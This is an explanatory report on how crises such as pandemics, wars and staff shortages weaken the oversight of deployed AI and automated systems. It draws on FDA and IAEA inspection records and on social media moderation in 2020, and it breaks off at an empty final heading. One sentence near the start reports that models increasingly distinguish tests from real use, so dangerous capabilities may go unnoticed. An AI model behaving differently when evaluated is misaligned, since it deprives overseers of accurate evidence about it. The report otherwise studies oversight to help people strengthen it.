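# How crises and emergencies weaken the oversight of AI systems in use

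## What overseeing AI in use takes, and how an emergency can weaken it

Hospitals, banks, social media companies, welfare offices and armies use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort cases, raise alarms and recommend or make decisions. A deployed AI system is an AI or other automated decision system in real use, rather than in development or testing. Overseeing such a system means checking what it does and being able to correct or stop it. People do this work inside institutions, which are disrupted by wars, pandemics, cyberattacks, financial panics and government shutdowns. The disruption often comes when organisations are short-staffed and rely most on their automated systems.

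Testing before release does not remove the need for oversight. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, point out that developers run most of these tests in controlled settings, that the same input can produce different outputs, and that the conditions of use change. They consider a system deployed once it is at least partly in operation, so a trial run on real customers counts as deployment. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability can go unnoticed until after release.

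### Who does the checking

The organisation that runs an AI system, its operator, oversees it most closely. Its employees check individual outputs before or after they take effect, which is called human review, and monitor the whole system by tracking error rates, complaints and changes in the incoming data. Outside auditors examine the system or organisation against a standard periodically, but less often, and work mostly from samples, logs and documents. A public authority regulates both operators and auditors. It sets requirements and can demand records, carry out inspections, issue fines or order a system to be switched off.

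These layers depend on each other. An auditor reads the operator's logs, and a regulator reads audits and incident reports. If the operator stops keeping logs in March, an auditor who arrives in September has no logs to examine for the months in between, and the regulator may never learn that anything is missing.

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish oversight from control. They use "control" for operational measures that act before or during a system's operation to prevent a failure, such as a dose limit on an infusion pump or a shutdown procedure. Oversight happens at the level of management and governance, or after the event, and mostly works by finding failures, repairing them and giving people reasons to avoid the next one. They concede that the distinction depends on how the system is described. A factory line with a human inspector at the end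 can be described as one system with a built-in control or as a machine plus an overseer. A reviewer who approves each output before it takes effect is a similar borderline case, though people ordinarily call that work oversight.

The distinction between controls and oversight matters in an emergency because they fail differently. A dose limit written into software works even when nobody is on shift. But Manheim and Homewood point out that control depends on a known system and sufficient feedback, and an emergency changes the conditions for which engineers set the limit. Oversight then requires somebody to notice that the limit is wrong.

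### The five parts of oversight capacity

Oversight capacity is the staff, access, data, legal powers and attention an institution has for overseeing AI systems in use. An emergency can take away any of them.

Oversight needs staff, and an emergency can make them unavailable. A pandemic makes reviewers ill, and in a funding lapse (a US government shutdown) an agency runs out of money and sends most of its people home. Oversight also needs access to the system, the site and the people who run it, and a closed border alone can cut off a foreign inspector. Institutions then often replace the normal visit with a substitute check that is remote, paper-based or automated.

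The data needed for oversight consists of the logs of what a system did and the later facts that show whether it was right. A cyberattack can lock or destroy the logs. Even if every record survives, an emergency can cause distribution shift, in which the data a model receives changes until it no longer resembles the data its developers built it on. Past accuracy figures are then weak evidence of present accuracy.

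A statute can remove a regulator's legal powers. An emergency exemption is a legal provision that lets an operator skip, delay or relax a safety requirement. While it applies, a regulator may have people, access and records but no legal grounds to act. A loss of attention is the hardest to see, because rosters and budgets don't record it. A fully staffed team with full access will still miss things if its managers spend the day on the emergency itself.

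Manheim and Homewood suggest a rough measure of oversight that multiplies three terms: coverage (the share of cases that someone checks), detection (the share of errors those checks catch) and remediation (the share of caught errors that someone puts right). Because the terms multiply, a zero in one makes the result zero, however high the others are. Staff absences mostly reduce coverage, while bad data and divided attention reduce detection. A regulator without powers may detect many errors but remedy none of them.

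### A review queue in an emergency

Suppose a team can review 8,000 cases a day and receives 7,000. It checks everything and has capacity for 1,000 more. Then an emergency keeps 40% of the staff away and raises the number of cases by 30%. The team can now review only 4,800 of the 9,100 cases it receives each day, so coverage drops to 53% and the backlog of overdue checks grows by 4,300 a day.

If the acute phase, the period in which the emergency still disrupts normal work, lasts 60 days, the backlog reaches 258,000. Now let everything return to normal on day 61, with all staff back and 7,000 cases a day. Only the 1,000 spare reviews can go towards the backlog, so clearing it takes 258 days:

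recovery time = length of emergency × (daily shortfall ÷ daily spare capacity) = 60 × (4,300 ÷ 1,000) = 258 days

The emergency lasts two months, but the gap in oversight lasts more than ten. Four fifths of that gap falls after the acute phase, when the emergency is no longer in the news and the office looks normal from outside. If the team works through cases in order of arrival, one that comes in on day 61 waits about 32 days. During that time, the person affected has no decision if outputs take effect only after review, and a wrong output stays in force unchecked if outputs take effect immediately.

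The two shocks are also worse together than apart. The staff absences alone would have left a backlog that takes 132 days to clear, and the extra cases alone one of 66 days. That makes 198, yet the combination costs 258, because the team's spare capacity can absorb only one of the shocks. A team with less slack does much worse. With 7,500 cases on a normal day instead of 7,000, the same emergency leaves 297,000 unchecked cases and 500 spare reviews a day, and recovery takes 594 days. An organisation that trims its review team to match ordinary demand saves money every day until the first emergency. (Some regulators might prefer to fix a minimum oversight level, the least review, monitoring and audit at which an operator may keep a system running.)

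### Judgement under stress and time pressure

This arithmetic assumes that each review is as effective as it was before the emergency, which is doubtful. If reviewers normally catch 90% of errors in the work they review but only 80% under strain, the share of all errors caught falls from 90% to 42%. Lower coverage alone would reduce it to 47%. These detection rates are invented, but research shows the direction of the effect and gives some idea of its size.

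*The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, a 2016 meta-analysis of experiments, found that acute stress impairs working memory, which holds information in mind while a person uses it, and cognitive flexibility, the ability to switch between ways of looking at a problem. Effects on inhibition were mixed. According to the summary in *Balancing Automatic-Controlled Behaviors and Emotional-Salience States*, stressed people got worse at ignoring irrelevant information but better at holding back an action. A reviewer needs working memory and cognitive flexibility to compare a file with a rule and notice that the usual pattern does not fit.

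Stress seems to harm decisions more when people run out of time. In *Acute stress impairs decision-making at varying levels of decision complexity* (2025), Doroc, Yadav and Murawski put 42 participants, mostly students, through a stressful session (a speech and mental arithmetic in front of observers) and a calm one. After each session, participants solved 72 puzzles, with up to 40 seconds to decide whether some selection from eight items could reach a target value without exceeding a weight limit. Among the 27 participants whose level of the stress hormone cortisol rose, a rise of one standard deviation went with a 1.7 percentage point drop in accuracy. The drop was 4.5 points on puzzles where they used the full 40 seconds, and 0.7 points on the rest, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers chose to compare these two groups of puzzles after seeing the data, so the difference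 is tentative and needs to be replicated.

Stress does not degrade every kind of choice. In *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting*, Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues (2024) reviewed the experiments on choosing between a small reward now and a larger one later. They found that stress had no effect on these choices, although several well-known studies had reported one.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion with too little checking, is the more pressing problem for AI oversight. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested for it in 28 pathology experts, who estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. A ten-second countdown ran for half the images. The advice helped on the whole. With the countdown running, it reduced the average error from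 15.3 percentage points to 12.2. Rosbach and colleagues also measured how far each expert moved towards the AI's estimate, on a scale from 0 (ignores it) to 1 (adopts it). Someone who first said 30%, saw an AI estimate of 50% and settled on 40% scores 0.5. The average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it.

Experts relied on the AI more under time pressure, but wrong advice did not overturn their correct judgements more often. This happened in 19 of 280 assessments (about 7%) with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. The resulting mistakes were larger with the countdown, at 27.8 points from the truth compared with 19.4. Nineteen cases in each condition is very few, and a countdown does not closely reproduce a growing caseload, as Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge. They also found that more experienced experts relied on the AI less, which is a concern where an emergency takes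 experienced staff away and leaves newcomers to oversee the AI.

Other studies of time pressure have conflicting results. *From 911 to Hospital*, a 2026 paper on ambulance medicine, cites studies in which people who had little time to observe before receiving the AI's advice relied on it more, while those who had enough time afterwards followed it less blindly. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an experiment with the opposite result, in which participants given more time were more willing to replace their first answer with the AI's. These findings may conflict less than they appear to, because an acceptance rate alone doesn't distinguish people who accepted the advice after thinking about it from people who accepted it because they ran out of time.

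Oversight depends on effort as well as time. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check emissions figures that supposedly came from an AI but contained errors planted by the researchers. Some workers had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure. This extra step led them to make fewer corrections and accept more wrong figures. They also rejected fewer right ones, so accuracy was about the same (68% with the extra step, 66% without). In safety reviews, however, a missed error usually does more harm than a needless second look. Workers who liked AI missed more errors than sceptics did, and offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth made no clear difference.

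It is unclear how far these findings apply to professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own field, while five of the nine that found it used paid online workers with no stake in the answer. Trained reviewers therefore probably resist bad advice better than those nine studies suggest. But the experts had time to do their jobs, and the experiments that do add stress or a countdown last minutes or hours, so they hardly test how a reviewer performs in the sixth week of an emergency.

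### Caused by the emergency, or only exposed by it

When oversight fails during an emergency, the emergency may have caused the weakness or may only have exposed one that was already there. The team that fell from full coverage to 53% had no shortfall before the emergency. A second team could never complete more than 4,800 reviews a day, so it covered only 69% of its 7,000 daily cases in ordinary times. It loses no staff in the emergency, but when cases rise to 9,100 a day, its coverage also falls to 53%. An investigator who saw only the emergency figures could not tell which team already had a shortfall.

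Many teams are probably of the second sort. Rao and colleagues drew on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US agencies, to list the obstacles to monitoring in ordinary conditions. Participants described a shortage of qualified people and logs scattered across different systems. They often had no reliable set of correct answers to check outputs against, and could see little of what outside suppliers' applications did with their data.

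Aqrawi-Whitcomb (2026), in *Managing the AI Future*, uses the term "institutional mirage" for a system that looks governed on paper but whose rules depend on working connections, usable records and officials with time to act. Aqrawi-Whitcomb's example is the Kurdistan Region of Iraq, which runs a digital payroll for more than 800,000 people and suffered 809 drone and missile attacks between February and April 2026. If the government added AI to that payroll, a strike that cut the connection might leave no one able to pause or override it. This scenario is hypothetical, so it identifies a danger but doesn't show that it has occurred.

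It can also be hard to separate the weaknesses an emergency causes from those it exposes. The team with only 500 spare reviews a day was already vulnerable, and the emergency meant that its recovery took 594 days instead of 258. Discovering a failure after a disaster doesn't show when it began, because investigators look harder then. That scrutiny is also one reason why some observers think crises eventually strengthen oversight. The most useful evidence is a record from before the emergency of how many cases the team checked, how many errors it caught and how late its audits ran. Without an earlier count, 53% could reflect a collapse or an ordinary month with more cases. A comparable organisation that the emergency didn't affect can substitute for the missing record, as can the speed at which capacity returns afterwards, though less well.

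## Medicine and nuclear inspectors in the 2020 pandemic

Two inspectorates counted their visits before, during and after the COVID-19 pandemic, which helps to distinguish the gaps in oversight that the emergency caused from those that already existed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which also regulates medical AI, inspects the factories that make drugs for the American market. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, checks that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use. The IAEA deploys about 275 inspectors, and the FDA had a similar number of posts for drug investigators in 2024, just under 270. When borders closed in March 2020, the FDA almost stopped inspecting foreign factories, while the IAEA continued its inspections.

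### The FDA's pause

FDA investigators visit a factory before the agency approves a drug, periodically once the drug is on sale, or after a complaint or other warning sign. The problems they look for are often visible only on site. In December 2022 the FDA began investigating contaminated eye drops that had blinded some users and killed others. Its investigators went to the factory and found that staff were not following procedures to keep microbes out.

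In March 2020 the FDA postponed every inspection it did not consider critical. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Drug Safety* (2022) that the FDA carried out three foreign inspections between March and 1 October 2020, compared with more than 600 in the same months of each of the two previous years. By April 2021 it had carried out another 18, mostly in China.

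GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024), a follow-up report, gives the yearly counts. The US fiscal year starts in October, so fiscal 2020 includes five normal months.

| Fiscal year | Foreign inspections | Of these, in India | US inspections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 977 | 305 | 694 | 1,671 |
| 2020 | 374 | 155 | 376 | 750 |
| 2021 | 59 | 9 | 306 | 365 |
| 2022 | 276 | 83 | 487 | 763 |
| 2023 | 621 | 212 | 444 | 1,065 |

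Between fiscal 2019 and 2021, the FDA's foreign inspections fell by 94% and its domestic ones by 56%. The agency resumed normal operations at home in July 2021 and began to do so abroad in March 2022, but its total for fiscal 2023 was still 36% below that of 2019. Had the FDA kept up its 2019 pace, it would have done about 3,700 more inspections from fiscal 2020 through 2023, which is more than two years' work.

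In fiscal 2021, 30% of FDA inspections found problems serious enough for regulatory action, up from 13% in 2019, probably because investigators mostly went where they already suspected something. But the FDA made only 365 inspections, compared with 1,671 in 2019. It therefore found serious problems at only about half as many factories, roughly 110 compared with 217, and nothing in the counts suggests that the other half had fixed their problems.

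The postponed visits also distorted the FDA's later choice of sites. The FDA ranks more than 4,000 sites by risk and works down the list as far as its staff allow, so not every factory gets a visit each year. During the pause, the number of sites never inspected, or not inspected in the past five years, rose. Those sites then competed for visits with the ones ranked riskiest. GAO found that higher-risk sites' share of planned inspections started to rise again only in fiscal 2024, partly because the FDA had decided to give some low-risk factories a shorter inspection. The backlog was still affecting the choice of sites that year.

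Shorter inspections clear a backlog faster but may find less. *Cyclospora outbreak followed years of declining FDA foreign inspections* (Perrone, 2026) describes a newer FDA pilot of one-day inspections. Former officials told Perrone that these are not equivalent to a traditional visit, which can take a week or more when there are serious problems to document.

### Investigators who left after the emergency

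The pandemic was only partly to blame for the drop in the FDA's foreign inspections. They had already fallen from fiscal 2016 to 2018, which the FDA attributed partly to a shortage of investigators. Inspections began to rise again in 2019, but the FDA still had a known staffing problem when the pandemic began.

The staffing problem then got worse, mostly after the pause. In November 2021, 20 of about 230 posts (9%) in the main pool of US investigators were vacant. By June 2024, 37 posts (16%) were vacant. Since the start of fiscal 2022, the FDA had hired 105 people into that pool and lost 105. Of those who left, 61% moved to other jobs inside the FDA, often for the same or higher pay and less travel.

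Inexperience explains more of the drop of 600 inspections a year than the 17 extra vacancies do. New investigators need two to three years before they can inspect a foreign factory alone, and in June 2024 more than a third of the pool had not reached that point. Senior investigators were spending time training them instead of inspecting. The vacancy rate was even higher for the FDA's posts in China and India, which require experienced people, with 11 of 16 vacant.

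When GAO asked why investigators left, FDA officials named travel first, along with pay, training, workload and the strain on home life. Two after-effects of the pandemic made the travel less attractive. Many other jobs now allowed remote work, so a job with up to 75% travel looked worse by comparison. The FDA had also come to rely more on European regulators' reports in place of some of its own inspections. It therefore sent fewer people to Europe, and a larger share of the remaining trips were long ones to India and China.

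GAO recommended that the FDA write a plan to deal with travel, workload and work-life balance. FDA officials had held off on one because lighter schedules would mean fewer inspections in the short run. In March 2026 the FDA replied that it was hiring and looking for ways to ease the burden on individual investigators. GAO still lists the recommendation as open. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes an agency still recovering in November 2026 from a mass departure of staff the year before, though its count of open jobs covers the whole FDA, not only investigators.

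FDA drug inspections have risen in recent years, from 522 in fiscal 2022 to 766 in 2023 and 972 in 2024, according to *FDA's drug quality report notes 'significant' uptick in inspections since pandemic* (Eglovitch, 2025). The FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* puts the number for fiscal 2025 at 1,248. These figures leave out inspections before a drug's approval, so they are not comparable with the 1,671 of 2019. Almost all of the 2025 increase was in the United States, where inspections rose from 432 to 702, while foreign inspections rose from 540 to 546. The 2025 edition was also the first to cover some 1,700 makers of medical gases, nearly all of them in the United States, which may account for part of the rise.

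The FDA has been making a larger share of its foreign inspections unannounced. Miller and Zeta, in *Investing in FDA's Inspectional Enterprise*, give figures for its two foreign offices. In India, 47% of 139 inspections were unannounced in fiscal 2025, and 87% of 76 in fiscal 2026 up to the summer. In China, the share rose from 19% of 192 to 61% of 114 over the same periods. Unless the pace picked up late in the year, both offices will have made fewer visits in 2026, though factories have less chance to prepare for each one.

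### What the substitute checks could not replace

While its investigators stayed at home, the FDA leaned on three substitutes: other regulators' inspection reports, requests for a factory's records, and live video.

The closest substitute for an FDA visit is an inspection report from a trusted foreign regulator that visited in person. The FDA has agreements with European regulators that let it accept their inspections in place of its own. It did so about 100 times in fiscal 2019 and more than 160 times in 2020. The number then fell because the pandemic had grounded the European inspectors too. It recovered to almost 200 in 2023, when the FDA needed the inspections less. The FDA has no such agreement with India or China, which have nearly 40% of the foreign factories. It can accept a European regulator's report on a factory in either country, but it did this only about 30 times in fiscal 2021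 and fewer than five times in 2023. The FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments* lists 392 routine inspections by foreign regulators that the agency recognised in fiscal 2025, none of them in India or China.

Records requests were the FDA's main substitute for inspections during the pandemic. The law obliges a drug factory to hand over records when the FDA asks for them. Before the pandemic, the FDA had used this power in place of inspection at only ten sites, which inspectors could not reach because of travel warnings. In fiscal 2021 it made nearly 600 such reviews. They were slow because factories did not always know what the FDA wanted and sent too much or the wrong thing, and most of the exchange ran by email. GAO also learned that a review meant to gather the same information as an inspection took about as long and largely occupied the same investigators, so it saved travel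 but hardly any labour.

Records worked much better for answering a single, well-defined question. When tests found toxic methanol in hand sanitisers in 2020, the FDA sent manufacturers about 700 records requests asking whether they were testing for contaminants. It sent about 170 more about liquid medicines after contaminated syrups were linked to over 300 deaths abroad. If a firm ignored the request or answered badly, the FDA could stop its goods at the border. This use of records has continued since the pandemic. According to Eglovitch, more than 60% of the firms and products that the FDA added to its import alerts over quality in fiscal 2024 were added because of a records request.

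The FDA made little use of live video, holding only nine remote evaluations of drug factories in three years. US staff had to run evaluations of factories in Asia in the middle of the night, and thick walls and machinery interfered with the wireless signal. Factory staff held the camera, so they chose what the investigator saw.

The law made that last weakness worse. The FDA can act against a factory that refuses to let a visiting investigator photograph a machine, but not against one that declines to point the camera at the machine during a video tour, because taking part in the tour is voluntary. The rule also hampered records reviews. All six industry groups that GAO interviewed thought a phone call would have made these reviews quicker, but FDA officials held that a live conversation would turn a compulsory records review into a voluntary evaluation, so investigators were reluctant to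 call. The FDA asked Congress for the power to compel participation in three successive budget requests.

All ten current and former investigators GAO interviewed preferred to inspect in person, except in limited cases such as a factory with a good record. Ten people are not a representative sample, and inspectors might be expected to favour inspections. But FDA officials agreed that remote work does not allow a full assessment of how a factory makes its drugs. Anyone overseeing an AI system remotely would have much the same difficulty if the operator chose the logs and ran the demonstration.

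### How the nuclear inspectors kept going

The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, declared at the start of the pandemic that verification would not stop. The IAEA (2021) reported that between 1 March and 30 November 2020 its staff carried out 1,680 inspections, 526 checks that a plant's design matched what the state had declared, and 131 visits under the agency's wider rights of access to sites and information. They reached roughly as many facilities as in 2019. For the whole of 2020, the IAEA counted 2,856 verifications in the field, compared with over 3,000 in 2018.

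An IAEA inspection is often smaller than an FDA one. IAEA visits over the nine months averaged about four and a half inspector-days each, and inspectors return to many sites repeatedly. The raw counts therefore exaggerate the contrast between the agencies, but these differences do not explain why the FDA carried out only three foreign inspections in half a year.

With commercial flights cancelled, the IAEA chartered aircraft for the first time and flew about 200 inspectors and technicians to sites in ten countries. Others drove long distances across several borders, or set out with no confirmed way home. Many had to isolate for up to two weeks on arrival. Over the year they spent 2,362 days in quarantine abroad, about one for every five or six days of work in the field. By mid-January 2021, 91 of the agency's staff in Vienna had tested positive for the virus, but only six of them had caught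 it on a mission.

Five governments and the European Commission provided €3.93 million for the charters, on top of the IAEA's normal travel budget. That is under 3% of a regular budget of €145 million. Some inspections needed no flights because the agency has resident staff in Tokyo and Toronto, and those two offices supported 130 inspections.

Legal obligations and detailed planning, as well as money, help explain the difference. The IAEA has agreements with states that oblige it to verify and oblige them to let it in. For each state, it draws up an annual plan that fixes which checks to make and how often. A missed check therefore leaves a specific objective unmet for that state, and the IAEA has to follow it up. If the FDA skips a factory, the site stays on a list that nobody expected the FDA to finish. The IAEA was still able to triage during the pandemic, and it rewrote its plans to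 put the most time-critical work first and moved other visits to later dates. It had also been preparing business continuity plans before the pandemic, and some governments helped by waiving quarantine for inspectors who tested negative.

Then there was the equipment. An inspector measures a batch of nuclear material once, closes the container or the room with a seal that shows any tampering, and leaves a camera running. As long as the seal is whole and the footage unbroken, the old measurement still holds. Inspectors call this continuity of knowledge: an unbroken chain of evidence that the material is still what and where it was when they last checked it. In 2020 the IAEA verified 23,600 seals, maintained 1,530 cameras and monitored 142 facilities remotely. Most of this was in place before anyone had heard of COVID-19, after two decades of investment. The FDA's video calls, by contrast,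 began during the emergency and depended on the factory's goodwill. (A tamper-evident log that keeps recording while the auditor is away would be the nearest equivalent for an AI system.)

During the pandemic, the IAEA postponed many visits to maintain its equipment, and states sent in far more of their reports late. The agency struggled most with unannounced and short-notice inspections, which deter cheating because states can't prepare for them. Chartered flights and quarantine gave states warning that inspectors were coming. The IAEA devised extra checks for each state concerned, but it expected the problem to continue into 2021.

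The IAEA drew conclusions about nuclear material in 183 of the 184 states with agreements in force. The exception was North Korea, where it had no inspectors at work. The agency was judging its own performance, and it had also decided which of its tasks were time-critical. Its recovery is easier to check. In 2021 its staff did the field work carried over from 2020, as Nuclear Engineering International reported. They also spent more than 14,600 days in the field, up from 12,767 the year before, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA says in-field verification back above pre-pandemic levels*. The FDA was still working around its backlog in 2024.

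### Iran after June 2025

Iran had been among the most closely inspected countries in the world. *Iran Atomic Inspections Continued at a Record Pace Last Year* (Tirone, 2020) reported that IAEA staff completed over 400 inspections there in 2019. In 2020, donors set aside €1.78 million of the charter money to get inspectors and technicians into the country. Regular inspections continued through the pandemic until a war disrupted them.

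In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in a 12-day campaign led by Israel. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three uranium-enrichment plants known to be working at the time. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed facilities since, or told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) what became of its highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. In a joint statement to the IAEA's board on 19 November 2026, the United States, Britain, France and Germany said that the agency had lacked continuity of knowledge about this stock for a year and a half.

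In the last quarter before that meeting, the agency's only inspections in Iran were at the Bushehr nuclear power plant, which the strikes had not damaged. Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan to the agency in 2025 but has not yet let anyone inspect it, and the IAEA is "increasingly concerned" about it, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

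The legal duty that the IAEA relied on in 2020 still exists. In October 2026, Grossi told the UN Security Council that Iran was legally obliged to grant access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). But the duty worked during the pandemic because governments wanted the inspectors to get through and helped them. Although the IAEA can hire a plane when there are no flights, it has no way to enter a site that the host government keeps shut.

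The two sides disagree about whether the emergency is over. The four Western governments pointed to Grossi's repeated statements that no technical obstacle remains and that inspectors have long been ready to return, and they accused Iran of stonewalling. Iran answers that the danger continues. A second war began on 28 February 2026, with further strikes on nuclear facilities. Iran has told the agency that talks on monitoring cannot go ahead under military threat, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Its ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, argued that holding Iran responsible for the disruption amounts to blaming the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster. One can accept that the attacks caused the break in inspections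 and still think Iran is now prolonging it.

According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*, the IAEA urged Iran in a report of 13 November to take "incremental steps" towards letting inspectors return. Even with full access, inspectors would have to find the uranium, measure it again and compare the result with a count from before June 2025. If the two figures differed, they would have no seals or footage from the months between to show whether bombs had buried the missing material or somebody had moved it. An FDA investigator who reaches a factory two years late, by contrast, can at least judge how it makes drugs today.

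## Social media moderation after the human reviewers were sent home in 2020

Social media companies lost most of their human reviewers in March 2020. Facebook, YouTube and Twitter already used classifiers, AI models that score each post for how likely it is to break the rules, and these took over many decisions from people. Lawfare's *COVID-19 and Social Media Content Moderation*, a commentary from the first weeks, called this unplanned change a "natural experiment". Comparing the months before and after it gives some idea of what the reviewers had contributed.

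### How moderation normally worked

Normally, when a classifier flags a post or a user reports one, a reviewer decides whether it breaks the rules. Users can appeal a removal, and a reviewer then looks at the post again. Software already removed some material without review, such as copies of posts that reviewers had judged before. But classifiers also flag many harmless posts. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), its reviewers clear millions of flagged videos every quarter.

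In a letter to a British parliamentary committee in May 2020, Facebook (2020) said it had about 35,000 safety and security staff, around half of them content reviewers. VentureBeat reported an estimate that users and software flagged more than three million items a day on Facebook. At the 10% error rate Facebook gave for its reviewers, they would make about 300,000 wrong decisions a day.

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, explained on a Facebook press call (2020) why reviewers could not simply do this work from home. Some spent long periods on posts about suicide or child exploitation. Their offices provided mental health support, training and compulsory breaks, which Facebook could not easily enforce in the homes of contractors' employees. Some posts also contained private data. According to the Lawfare commentary, many reviewers also lacked the right equipment at home, and children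 there might see the screen.

### What the companies changed

On 16 March, Facebook (2020) announced that it would send all its contract reviewers home that week. It moved the most sensitive posts, such as those about suicide, child exploitation and terrorism, to full-time employees and left more of the rest to software. Three days later it warned users that it would never review some of their reports. Facebook was thus discarding part of its backlog, which the review team in the worked example had instead let grow. People whose posts Facebook removed could still say they disagreed, but it would probably not review the post again.

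YouTube announced that its systems would remove some videos before any person had seen them. Creators could still appeal, but YouTube expected appeals to take longer. It also stopped issuing strikes, its formal penalties against creators, for videos that no person had reviewed, unless it was highly confident that the video broke the rules. It could keep other unreviewed videos out of search results and recommendations, which does less damage than removal if the video turns out to be harmless. Twitter promised not to permanently suspend any account based on automation alone, according to Central Florida Public Media's *Facebook, YouTube Warn Of More Mistakes As Machines Replace Moderators*.

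All three companies warned that they would make more mistakes, but they still had some choice over which kind. Suppose a classifier gives 1,000 posts a middling score, and half of them break the rules. Reviewers would normally look at each one. Without them, the company can set a low threshold for automatic removal and take down all 1,000, including 500 harmless posts, or set a high threshold and leave all 1,000 up, including 500 that break the rules. A more accurate classifier would give fewer posts a middling score, but no company can build one in the week its reviewers go home.

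### YouTube removed too much

YouTube described its choice similarly and decided to remove too much rather than too little. It accepted the lowest accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled. YouTube said the removed videos included dares, challenges and other content posted innocently.

YouTube removed 11.4 million videos in the second quarter of 2020, up from 6.1 million in the first. Appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000 and reinstatements from about 41,000 to 161,000, according to The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI*. About half of appeals succeeded, up from a quarter.

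Creators appealed against fewer than 3% of the removals, and those whose videos broke no rule are more likely to appeal, so it does not follow that half of all removals were wrong. Reinstated videos make up 0.7% of removals in the first quarter and 1.4% in the second, which gives a rough minimum for wrongful removals. The true figure is probably higher, especially for the second quarter, because creators who received no strike had less reason to appeal. But many removals did little harm. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reports that 42% of the removed videos had no views.

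Wrongful removals could do serious harm in Syria, where campaigners use social media to document possible war crimes. Scores of activists there lost their accounts overnight, often with no right to appeal, according to a POLITICO article that the Hungarian government reposted (2020). Classifiers have trouble telling terrorist propaganda from a record of an atrocity, because the two can contain the same images.

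### Facebook missed posts that needed a person

Facebook's enforcement figures rose in some cases and fell in others. The table shows how many millions of posts the company took action on, for example by removing them. The figures for the first two quarters come from Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* and from *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* by Guy Rosen, the Facebook vice-president responsible for enforcement. The third-quarter figures come from Rosen's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020*.

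| Platform and type of post | Jan–Mar 2020 | Apr–Jun 2020 | Jul–Sep 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram, suicide and self-injury | 1.3 | 0.28 | 1.3 |
| Instagram, child nudity and sexual exploitation | 1.0 | 0.48 | 1.0 |
| Facebook, child nudity and sexual exploitation | 8.6 | 9.5 | 12.4 |
| Facebook, violent and graphic content | 25.4 | 15.1 | 19.2 |
| Facebook, hate speech | 9.6 | 22.5 | 22.1 |

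Action against suicide and self-injury posts fell by 79% on Instagram, which Facebook owns, and by 46% on Facebook, from 1.7 million posts to 911,000. Yet Zuckerberg had said in March that more people would work on suicide prevention. Rosen attributed the drop to the shortage of reviewers. One missing decision can leave many copies of a post in place because, as he explained, reviewers' decisions also help the software find and remove identical or nearly identical posts.

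Rosen added that the remaining reviewers dealt with the most harmful posts in these categories first, so the harm may have grown less than the counts suggest. But more people probably needed help. Gerrard (2020), in *The COVID-19 Mental Health Content Moderation Conundrum*, reported that calls to British mental health charities such as SANE and Anxiety UK had risen by 200% by early May. Gerrard also doubted that software could recognise distress on Instagram, where people often discuss depression through jokes and memes.

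Twitter had published no figures for 2020 when POLITICO compared the companies later that year. French campaigners against racism and antisemitism had noticed over 40% more hate speech on Twitter, and found that the company had removed fewer than 12% of those posts. The count is the campaigners' own, and POLITICO gives no pre-pandemic removal rate for comparison.

### Why Facebook's appeals collapsed

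Facebook largely stopped offering users appeals in the second quarter of 2020. As a result, appeals against its removals for adult nudity fell from 2.3 million in the first quarter to 12,600 in the second, according to Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020). Appeals over hate speech fell from 1.3 million to 30,000, although the company acted against more than twice as many posts. Instagram recorded no appeals.

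Without appeals, few wrongly removed posts came back on Instagram. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, compared the first two quarters of 2020 for posts that Instagram had removed as child nudity or sexual exploitation. Users won 16,200 appeals over such posts in the first quarter, but Instagram restored 10 in the second. If it had restored the same share of removals as in the first quarter, about 7,800 would have come back. Rosen said that Facebook reviewed many of the cases in which users registered disagreement, but on Instagram this evidently did little to replace appeals.

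YouTube and Instagram both handed more decisions to software, but YouTube's reinstatements quadrupled while Instagram's almost disappeared. YouTube's rose partly because it put extra staff on appeals and found more of its own mistakes. The number of overturned decisions is therefore an unreliable measure of accuracy, and Instagram's low number doesn't show that its moderation was nearly perfect.

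Facebook restored some posts in bulk. In the second quarter it put back 533,000 posts that it had removed as terrorist content, all without a formal appeal, compared with about 199,000 restored in the first. Users had appealed against only 180,100 such removals in the first quarter, so individual complaints are unlikely to account for the increase. Facebook gave no explanation, but engineers may have discovered that a classifier had made the same mistake many times and reversed all of those removals at once.

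### Other changes in the same months

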